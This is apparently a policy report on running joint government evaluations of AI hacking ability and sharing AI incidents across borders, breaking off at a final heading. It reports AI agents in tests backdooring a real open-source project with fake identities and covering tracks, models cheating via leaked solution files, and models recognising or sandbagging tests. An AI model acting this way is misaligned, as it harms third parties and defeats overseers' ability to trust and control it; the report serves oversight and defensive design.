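The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change and Britain's new role as coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which leaves China and India outside the network.

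The United States is a partly committed member. Its testing body, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But the United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

The first exercise took place in San Francisco in November 2024, according to the European Commission. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which tested AI agents, meaning models that use tools and take many steps on their own. All the members except the United States carried out the third exercise.

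Singapore led the half of the third exercise that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 23%.

Those figures depend on who did the grading. Two other models graded the same results and disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The human graders also disagreed with each other, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Hacking tests mostly avoid this problem because a model either reaches the target or does not. Britain led the half on hacking, and its results are relevant to nearly every choice below.

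### Fix the decision first

The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to establish why they are testing before they choose any tasks. This is harder with a partner, because two governments may have different purposes that cannot both be met with a single score. One may want to know whether to warn its power companies. For that, the testers should measure the most the model can do, using their best prompts, a generous budget and no safeguards. The other may want to know whether its ministries can safely buy the model, which requires measuring typical behaviour with the safeguards on.

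France's institute suggests asking which results would change the next step. Partners should write down the answer with a numerical threshold. For instance, they could agree that if a model gets through a chosen network in more than half of its runs, both governments will warn operators of critical infrastructure within a week. If no score would change what either government does, they don't need to pay for the evaluation.

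They should also write the test plan and a draft of the report before they receive the model. NAAIMES calls this preregistration and describes it as good practice for any evaluation. In a joint evaluation, it also prevents either side from raising objections to the method only after seeing a result it dislikes.

### Get access to the model

Testing before release gives governments time to warn people and the developer a chance to strengthen its safeguards. But it depends on the developer's goodwill, and the time is short (four days for GPT-6.2 Astra). Testing after release usually requires only an ordinary account, but attackers also have access by then.

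Testers then have to choose whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A test with safeguards on measures what an ordinary customer could do, while a test without them measures what someone could do after stealing the weights or finding a way past the safeguards. Running both is worthwhile for a closed model, because the difference shows how much the safeguards achieve. For an open model, the result without safeguards matters more because users can remove them.

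Access also varies in depth. Some testers can only send prompts and read replies, while others can see the model's internal activity or retrain it. Deeper access makes tests more accurate, but it also gives thieves more ways to steal the model. Testers also need to keep their tasks private, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect testers' privacy especially poorly. An access agreement should therefore bar the developer from keeping the tasks or training on them.

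The developer may also withdraw access because of its own government. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Washington made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

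The US government changed its position within three weeks of those reports, according to a Telegraph article cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain then tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But nothing prevents another such request, and the British institute has closer relations with American developers than any other foreign tester.

To limit the damage if a developer withdraws access, partners should get written agreement on the model version, the number of days of access and the right to publish, and agree that results obtained before a withdrawal remain usable. They should also keep an open model running in the joint set-up, so that it still works if a closed model is withdrawn. A partnership that included CAISI would have the most secure access, since CAISI has its own testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier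 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May. However, including CAISI makes it harder for the partners to share results later.

### Choose tasks the model has not seen

| Task | What the model has to do | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single flaw | Find or exploit one weakness in a program | Quick, cheap and easy to repeat | Does not show whether the model can carry out a whole attack |
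| Capture-the-flag exercise | Break into a small system and return a hidden piece of text, the flag | Clear success or failure; many public sets | Public sets leak into training data |
| Simulated network | Work through many steps from first access to a final goal | Closest to a real intrusion | Takes months to build, so few exist |

The right kind of test depends on the decision it will inform. Tests on single flaws suit a government that wants to know how fast software makers will have to patch. Tests on simulated networks suit one that is worried about its power grid. Capture-the-flag exercises are the easiest for a new partnership because two institutes can start on them within days.

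The tasks should also be neither too easy nor too hard, because a test cannot be used to compare models that all solve every task or all solve none. Many older task sets are now too easy for strong models. Partners should first try a few tasks on a comparable model and keep those it solves some of the time.

Models can also score well on public tasks by remembering the solutions, because developers train them on internet text that may include both the tasks and their solutions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute, concludes that testers must withhold a large share of a test set to reduce this risk substantially. In a joint evaluation, each institute could write some private tasks and run them alongside a public set of similar difficulty. If a model does much better on the public tasks, those tasks were probably in its training data.

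Models can also cheat without having seen the task. NAAIMES lists cases where they searched for answers online or found solution files left in the test environment. A person, or another model under human supervision, has to read the transcripts to catch this.

NAAIMES's guidance covers question-and-answer tests that a computer can grade. It leaves tests of agents, which include almost every serious hacking test, to other documents. The members plan to work on agents next, so for now the third exercise is the most useful thing the network has published on hacking.

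### Fix the tools, the budget and the number of runs

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking half of that exercise on two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped with the analysis. The tasks came from two public sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Cybench supplied 40 at professional level, and Intercode supplied 79 that proved much easier. The testers ran Cybench with code from the US body CAISI, although the United States did not join the exercise.

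The institutes agreed on a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Baseline | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is | 0.7 | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values; Model F was largely unaffected |
| Token budget per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | 10 | Analysis of smaller numbers | Uncertainty stopped falling after about 5 |
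| Prompt | Standard | Two versions with extra instructions on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools for running code | Bash and Python | One of the two removed | Slightly fewer successes and far more tokens |

The choice of task set mattered more than any of these settings. In one set of runs with the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F's success rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. Two governments could therefore report hacking scores for Model E that differ by 57 points, even if both tested it correctly.

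The temperature result shows how a difference can hide. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F probably held steady because the testers had also set stricter limits on which words it could pick. Two institutes that both report "temperature 1.0" may thus have run quite different tests. (The key findings at the end of the report swap the two models on this point, so anyone who relies on them should check the analysis.)

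Broken test environments caused more problems than most of the settings. A keyword search found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A stronger model would have worked around many of these faults, but the scores probably still understate what the two models could do.

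The result on token budgets may not hold for newer models. Models E and F were weak enough that extra tokens mostly led to more repetition. On failed Cybench tasks, Model E used up its budget about 81% of the time, often repeating itself, while Model F tended to abandon the task. But a bigger budget might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol against Zero Energy. A sensible procedure is to raise the budget in a trial until the success rate levels off, then fix it at that level for both institutes.

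Testers should do this tuning on separate tasks, because the score will be too high if they adjust their prompts on the same tasks they report. NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, then 70 to 80% of the set for tuning and the rest for the final score. Both institutes also need full logs of every run, including the exact model version, the code version and the company that hosted the model, since hosts sometimes run compressed copies that perform worse.

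### Run the test in isolation

In the British institute's July 2026 test on the live internet, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute said no real-world harm resulted. After a similar episode in a joint evaluation, one government might have to explain to another why its test had attacked a company in the other's country.

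Disconnecting the test machines from the internet largely removes that risk but can distort the results. In the third exercise, an automated review found failed attempts to reach the internet in nearly all of the roughly 40 hardest Intercode tasks. Some of those tasks may have been hard mainly because the agent could not download what it needed.

The best compromise is a closed network with local copies of the websites and software that the tasks require. It takes more work to build, but the partners can share the copies, which removes one more difference between their set-ups. They should also agree that the institute whose machines the agents are using can stop a run at any hour, because it will have to answer for anything that escapes.

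### Compare the results

Suppose two institutes each give the same model ten attempts at the same simulated network, and one records six successes while the other records three. A minister who reads "60%" in one report and "30%" in the other will assume somebody has made a mistake.

A success rate from ten runs is only an estimate. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the Wilson interval is a good choice when there are few runs. For k successes in n runs, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

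(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31 to 83% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11 to 60% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50 to 69% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22 to 40% |

With ten runs each, any underlying rate from 31 to 60% fits both institutes' results. This overlap is only a rough guide, but a direct calculation supports the same conclusion. If chance alone had spread the nine successes over the 20 runs, the institutes would have differed by at least three successes about 37% of the time, so the minister should conclude nothing from the gap. With 100 runs each, chance would produce a gap as large as 60 to 30 less than once in 10,000 times.

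Partners rarely need 100 runs. With about 42 runs each, they would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 60% and 30%. The median successful attempt in the British test of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 42 runs would cost each institute about $7,000, although failed runs can cost more. The exercise that found five attempts per task to be enough averaged its results over dozens of tasks. The partners have only one network to test on, so they have to repeat the test more often.

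Even then, the interval applies only to that network. Testers need several networks to estimate how the model would do on networks in general. ISED makes the same point with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its likely score on similar questions is between 74% and 89%, so a rival that scores 87% is not clearly better.

A gap between 60 and 30 successes out of 100 reflects a real difference between the two institutes' tests, but not necessarily in the model. One institute's copy of the network might contain a misnamed file that ruins half of the attempts. One might have stopped each run at 2.5 million tokens when half of the successful attempts needed more. Or one might have left the safeguards on, so that the model refused half the time. Any of these would reduce a 60% success rate to 30%, and another thousand runs would make the lower figure more precise without correcting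 the error.

The scoring method can create an even larger gap between results. Some testers report the average success rate, while others count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The second figure is the better guide when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the first is better when a single failure would shut the attacker out. In the third exercise, about half of the Intercode tasks had both successful and failed attempts.

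When two institutes' results differ by more than chance would explain, each should run the other's set-up without changing anything. If the same set-up scores low at both institutes, the partners can compare settings one by one until they find the cause. If the same institute scores low with both set-ups, they should check its machines and its copy of the model. It is much better to do this with an open model before the real test, since there will be no time in the four days before a launch.

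### Allow for models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. In the third exercise's English-language tests on fraud and leaks, testers noticed at least seven cases in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. NAAIMES asks testers to report when a model mentions being tested, but warns that a model that never mentions a test may still have recognised one.

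The main worry in a hacking test is that a model will hold back. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low one, because a model that fails to break into a network may still have the ability but have held back or failed by chance. Testing on realistic networks helps, as does reading the transcripts of failed runs for signs that the model held back. Partners should be most careful when a low score would be convenient, for example when a government hopes to approve a purchase.

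### Decide who sees the results

When the network's members listed their points of agreement in February 2026, they had not settled how open to be about their evaluation methods. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a tension between openness and the danger that others will copy harmful abilities. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed that the British and American institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

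ISED has since offered a workable answer that sets out what each of three audiences should receive. The public gets the evaluation's purpose, an outline of the method, and the score with its uncertainty. Trusted governments and testing bodies can also get sensitive details, such as how testers got past the safeguards. The developer gets whatever it needs to fix the model. Developers have taken a similar approach to biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* separates what companies should publish from what they should share only with trusted experts and what they should keep private.

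The partners should decide which kinds of findings belong in each of these groups before the test, when nobody knows whom the results will embarrass. A separate rule should cover unpatched flaws that a model discovers in real software during a test, so that the software's maker hears of them before other governments do.

American secrecy is the largest obstacle to a shared evaluation. Trump's order of June 2026 classified the government's process for measuring models' hacking ability and the threshold at which a model falls under review, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The rest of the framework is not classified, but the White House chose to show it only to participating companies. Axios'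 *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allies outside the process therefore have to guess what the framework says.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a secret evaluation cannot build trust, the main reason to hold one. It accepted that details useful to attackers should stay secret but saw no reason to hide the definitions and criteria. The same separation would also work for a joint evaluation. An American tester who cannot show partners a classified score could still run unclassified tasks with them and compare the results.

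### Choose a host

The network is the best host because it has people who can run the tests and members who will show each other their logs. None of the other forums has both. The network also has shared code, written guidance and experience finding its own mistakes.

It cannot make a developer hand over a model, and its exercises so far have been about methods. Seah and colleagues state that test results were not the main concern. Evaluating models to help ministers decide whether to act would be new work, and some of the ten members may not want to do it. The partners should therefore start with a few institutes and let others join later. Britain, Australia and the EU have already run hacking tests together, and Britain, Canada, France and Japan have a political mandate from the Paris Call.

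The G7 would be well placed to use the results. All its members are represented in the network, Germany and Italy through the EU, and its ministers can ask for a report and act on it. But the G7 has no testers of its own, and the United States takes over its presidency in 2027.

The Quad would add little except India, since its other three members already belong to the network. India's participation matters, but the simplest way to include India is to invite it to a network exercise. The Quad's dialogues on AI conformity assessment could help prepare for that.

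G20 members that compete to build the strongest models are unlikely to share test logs with each other. The G20 is better suited to agreeing on what every evaluation report should include, such as the token budget, the safeguards and the number of runs. The Chapel Hill wording on measurement science is a sufficient mandate for this. The UN's scientific panel could explain the published results to governments that have no testers of their own.

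The choice would be different if the main aim were to persuade Chinese developers to accept the findings, because they have little reason to trust a network that excludes China. A separate exercise with a Chinese institute, using an open model and public tasks, would not require either side to reveal secrets. It could build on the initiative that a Chinese research body launched in Geneva in July.

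The network should also start with an open model. The American review covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so a joint test of the next strong open model would cover one that the review leaves out. The partners could download the model on the day it is released, and no government or developer could withdraw their access during the test.

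## How to set up cross-border incident sharing

Incidents, unlike shared evaluations, can't be scheduled. The first people to notice one rarely know who else is exposed, and their lawyers may advise them to keep quiet. Partners therefore have to agree in advance on who reports, what a report contains, who receives it and how quickly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases from safety-critical industries and lists seven design choices, including whether reporters can stay anonymous and what happens after a report arrives.

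Banks, software makers and response teams already have forms, deadlines and contact lists that a new arrangement could use. Few of these were designed for AI agents, and several kinds of AI incident aren't covered by any of them.

### Define what is reportable

The OECD has the most widely usable definitions. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

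The hazard definition is too broad for an urgent channel, because almost anything a strong hacking model does could plausibly lead to harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs that Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. The first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and closer review found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about. If every automated alert had gone to a foreign response team, that team would have received more than two million alerts for each real incident.

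A first agreement could use these thresholds:

| Event | Report it when | Who reports | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | AI carried out or substantially helped an attack that disrupted a service or exposed data | The victim, or a developer that notices the misuse | 24 hours |
| Near miss | An AI system acted without permission against a real outside target and failed | Whoever was running the system | 24 hours |
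| Dangerous capability or discovery | A model passes a threshold the partners set in advance, or finds a weakness that many countries share | The tester or developer | 5 days, and before release if possible |
| Theft of weights | Someone has copied unpublished weights, or probably has | The developer | 24 hours |

Near misses have the same reporting deadline as incidents that cause harm, because an attack that fails against a careful target may succeed against the next one. Related actions should go into a single report.

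### The deadlines already in law

Companies in Europe and California already have reporting duties. A new arrangement should reuse the existing deadlines where it can, so that a security team doesn't have to prepare another report in the middle of an attack.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
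| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code adds 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| NIS2, the EU directive on essential services | Organisations in 18 sectors, to a CSIRT or other authority | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later |
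| DORA, the EU regulation on financial firms' technology | Financial firms, to their supervisor | Major incident | 4 hours after rating it major and at most 24 after noticing it; update within 72 hours; final report a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Makers of digital products, to a CSIRT and the EU's cyber agency | Flaw under active attack, or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72, then a final report |
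| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so officials should check which dates currently apply.

The EU and California treat the theft of model weights very differently. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to report such a theft within five days. Under California's SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign spy service copied a Californian company's weights and nobody was hurt, the company might have to report the theft to the EU but not to California.

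Most of these duties also apply only when there is harm, so they don't cover failed attacks or dangerous capabilities that a tester discovers. They fall on developers and operators, which leaves out a government institute running somebody else's model. Misuse of open-weight models is even harder to catch, because the developer cannot see it and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

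Even when a victim reports an incident, the report may not show the part AI played. According to written evidence to the UK Parliament on a bill, organisations would classify the failure of an AI system in critical infrastructure by its effects, such as the number of users affected, rather than its cause. As a result, nobody would recognise the same failure when it happened elsewhere. The AI Security Institute would also receive no incident data under the bill, according to the same evidence.

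Finally, these laws do little to get reports shared between countries. A CSIRT that receives a NIS2 report must inform other affected EU members, but it has no equivalent duty towards Britain, India or Japan.

### Set severity levels

The OECD framework has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. They measure how much harm has happened or could happen, which is useful for statistics but a poor guide to urgency. A serious incident may have ended last month and need no immediate action, while a hazard may involve an agent that is still sending malicious code to strangers. Partners should therefore rate urgency separately, as "act now", "act this week" or "over".

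Reporting deadlines usually start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, which gives it little reason to look for incidents. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026. The company missed it in an initial search of roughly 141,000 transcripts and found it only in August, while collecting records for the evaluation group METR. An agreement should require anyone who reports an incident to search for similar ones and say when the search will finish.

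### Choose a format

The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, of which 39 are optional. They fall into four groups: who is reporting and to whom, what happened, how bad the effects are, and what caused the incident. A firm sends an initial, an intermediate and a final report, and fills in more items each time. According to an unofficial online guide, 19 items are essential in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate report and 48 in the final report.

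Each national authority decides how much of the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) to adopt. FIRE sets no reporting triggers or deadlines, and the Financial Stability Board does not collect the reports. A machine-readable version of the format lets authorities combine reports from different firms without retyping them.

Its routing fields are especially useful across borders. Suppose a bank sends a report to authorities A and B, and A forwards it to C. The report lists A and B as recipients, A as the forwarding sender and C as the forwarding recipient, so C knows that the bank did not contact it directly. Before forwarding anything, A should have a sharing arrangement with C and a way to tell the bank that it has forwarded the report.

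The OECD's framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. It covers the AI side much better, as a comparison of the two shows:

| Question | FIRE | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who is reporting? | Name, identifiers, country, contact with email and phone | Role, affiliation and link to the incident (mandatory) |
| What happened? | Title, description, type, how the firm discovered it | Title and description (mandatory) |
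| When? | Date and time markers, changes since the last report | Date of first known occurrence |
| Which AI system? | No heading of its own | Name and version, developer, level of autonomy, interaction with other AI systems |
| How bad is it? | Severity, with scales for financial, operational, reputational and external impact | Level of severity and type of harm (mandatory) |
| Who else has the report? | Current and earlier recipients, forwarding | No criterion |
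| What caused it? | Cause, origin, lessons, remedies | Link between the AI system and the incident (mandatory), actions taken, steps to reproduce it |

The OECD's seven mandatory criteria do not include the date, the country or the name of the AI system. A response team could do little with a report that lacked all three. Anyone who adopts the framework can make more criteria mandatory (Perset et al.), and partners should add these three.

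The simplest joint form would take its structure and routing from FIRE and add the OECD's questions about the AI system. An authority that wants full alignment with FIRE cannot add new items, but it can issue guidance on what to write in the free-text fields. Partners could therefore use the incident description field to ask for the model's name and version, the state of its safeguards and its degree of autonomy. The FSB plans a workshop on FIRE in 2027, where members could propose dedicated fields for AI.

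### Choose a channel

Urgent reports should go through national CSIRTs. Their staff handle intrusions every day, and many teams already know each other through FIRST, a worldwide association of response teams. APCERT, the Asia-Pacific group, includes teams from Australia, China, India and Japan.

Suppose a Japanese power company finds an AI agent in its network. The company tells Japan's incident response team, which removes the company's name and extracts the traces the agent left, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints. The team sends these to its counterparts abroad in STIX, a standard format that security software can read, and defenders there search their logs for the same traces. If the agent ran on a commercial model, the team also contacts the developer, which can find and close the account.

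AI security institutes need a named contact at their national CSIRT, because the two often belong to different parts of government. A country outside the established groups can at least find someone to call in the UN's contact directory.

Unpatched flaws should go through a separate process called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the software maker privately, and the two agree on when to publish, often up to 90 days later. When many products share a flaw, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center contacts all the makers. Once users can install a fix, the details are published with an identifier from the public CVE catalogue, so that everyone knows which flaw is meant.

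Chinese law complicates this route. Since 2021, makers of network products in China have had to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give unpublished details to a foreign organisation unless it makes the product. A Chinese partner may therefore be unable to share an unpatched flaw legally, and a flaw that a foreign team reports to a Chinese company will soon reach the state.

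### Mark who may see a report

Response teams label what they send with the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains. The sender chooses the label.

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients | A working attack on unpatched software |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The victim's name |
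| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it | Traces that power companies should look for |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A warning to other AI testers |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a patch |

A sender should label each part of a report separately. If the whole report carries the label its most sensitive paragraph needs, the power companies will not see the traces. The Traffic Light Protocol is also not legally binding, so partners need to check whether their freedom-of-information laws could force them to release a report marked RED.

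Too much detail in an incident report can help attackers. The Firefox experiment showed that attackers can use AI to work backwards from a published fix to the flaw, and a report that describes an unpatched flaw would give them an even earlier start. A report that includes a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would also help them. Entries in the OECD's optional field for steps to reproduce an incident should always be edited before they go into a public database. A central store of complete reports would also be an obvious target for spies, which is a good reason to copy the FSB and let each country keep its own reports.

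### Protect the reporter

A company that reports an incident may be handing evidence to a regulator, a prosecutor or a customer who wants to sue. Banks raised this worry about FIRE too, and the FSB (2025) changed the final version to address confidentiality and legal liability.

Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase the reporter's liability. American law has protected companies that share signs of an attack, but Congress let that protection lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. Aviation gives reporters stronger protection. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before analysing the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reported within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

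An AI agreement could follow the same principle. Partners would promise not to use a promptly filed report as evidence against whoever filed it, but they could still act on evidence from other sources. Without that exception, a company could escape the consequences of serious negligence by reporting it first.

### The July 2026 test, hour by hour

In late July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the models had open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's Mythos 5 model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

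In the worst incident, an agent running Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours. A member of the public examined the code and posted a warning, and the maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

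AISI's monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July. If every clock had started then, these deadlines would have followed:

| After the alert | Deadline | Would anyone have had to report? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | DORA, first notice | No. No financial firm had a major incident |
| 24 hours | NIS2 and Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | Almost certainly not. The project never accepted the code, and AISI is outside the EU |
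| 2 days | AI Act, critical infrastructure | No. No essential service failed |
| 5 days | EU code, serious cyber breach | Doubtful. Anthropic would have had to treat a failed attack during someone else's test as a serious breach |
| 15 days | SB 53 | No. Nobody was hurt, and the model deceived a maintainer, not its developer |

Under FIRE, nobody else would have received a report, because no bank was involved. The event was a hazard under the OECD's definitions, so reporting it was voluntary and open to anyone. Coordinated disclosure did not apply either, because the agent was trying to add a flaw and had not found an existing one.

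What actually happened depended on AISI's judgement and a stranger's vigilance:

| Who | When they learned |
|---|---|
| The maintainer | During the attack, from the public warning |
| AISI's evaluation team | Within minutes of the alert; it stopped all the runs within an hour |
| GitHub, which hosted the project | Between 28 July and 4 August; AISI's account gives no exact date |
| Anthropic | By 4 August at the latest |
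| The public and, as far as AISI's account shows, other governments | 4 August, a week after the alert |

The warning apparently came before AISI knew about the attack, since the agent had time to cover its tracks in response. Whoever posted it could not have known that the code came from a government's test. On the day AISI published, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quoted Anthropic as looking forward to learning more about the incident from the institute. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had told the police.

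AISI did well to contain the incident within an hour and publish within a week, but other testers needed to know sooner. AISI says its configuration was common practice, so institutes elsewhere may have been running the same models with open internet access that week. Under the thresholds suggested above, AISI would have called GitHub at once, because one agent had left accounts and instructions there that later agents reused. Within 24 hours, it would have told the maintainer's national CSIRT and sent other testing bodies a GREEN warning to disconnect their agents from the internet.

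Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, argues that AISI was responsible in this case because it ran the operation, even though others had built the models. Whoever runs an agent should also report its incidents, since they have the logs and can stop the agent.

Britain had no obvious rule of this kind. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked how AISI systematically received information on incidents in critical infrastructure. The minister described AISI's collaboration with AI developers but named no reporting system (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September the chair of a Commons committee wrote to the government to ask what reporting requirements applied to events such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

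### The cryptography disclosures

The second case involved published research rather than a cyberattack. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had found the results. The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) explains that one paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

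The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than expected. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. NIST, which issues those standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

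That same week, American officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other discoveries, which concerned cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that the British agency confirmed these were separate from Anthropic's work. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and the discoveries remain unpublished.

None of the legal deadlines above would have applied to Anthropic's papers, because a mathematical result harms nobody until someone uses it. Ordinary vulnerability disclosure does not suit them well either, because no single company can patch an encryption standard. Replacing one takes years, so a 90-day delay would not have given users enough time to switch. Publishing the papers with an expert assessment was a good substitute. The papers came out on November 30 and the panel's assessment is dated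 November, which suggests that its members had seen the papers in advance.

The unpublished discoveries need the opposite treatment, with the details marked RED and the advice to switch marked CLEAR. This protects systems that still use the weak cryptography, but governments outside the small group that knows the details have to take the advice on trust and cannot work out which of their systems to replace first. The group could help by privately telling each national CSIRT which kinds of product are affected and how urgently to replace them, without explaining the weakness.

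The two sets of findings were also easy to confuse. Someone who had read only that AI had "broken encryption" might have delayed the move to lattice-based standards while officials were urging everyone to hurry. Every warning should have its own identifier, as flaws in the CVE catalogue do, and list any unrelated warnings it could be confused with.

### Feed the lessons back

Public databases record incidents. The AI Incident Database lists the July case as incident 1633 and links to four reports on it. But testers and developers also need to know what to change.

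After the incident, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an agent during a test, and checks that each task can be solved as intended. By 28 September, it had turned the incident into a new test. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software to reach its users, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

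On 23 October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did, alongside Anthropic's own. In the institute's replay of the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Testers elsewhere can apply this finding by using a closed network rather than relying on a warning in the prompt.

These lessons took two to three months to appear. Partners should ask for a short GREEN note within 30 days that covers the cause and any change other testers should make. The full analysis can come later. FIRE's final report already has fields for cause, lessons and remedies. According to the BIS, an organisation of central banks, the report also records whether the cause was internal, external or at a third party.

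### Choose a host

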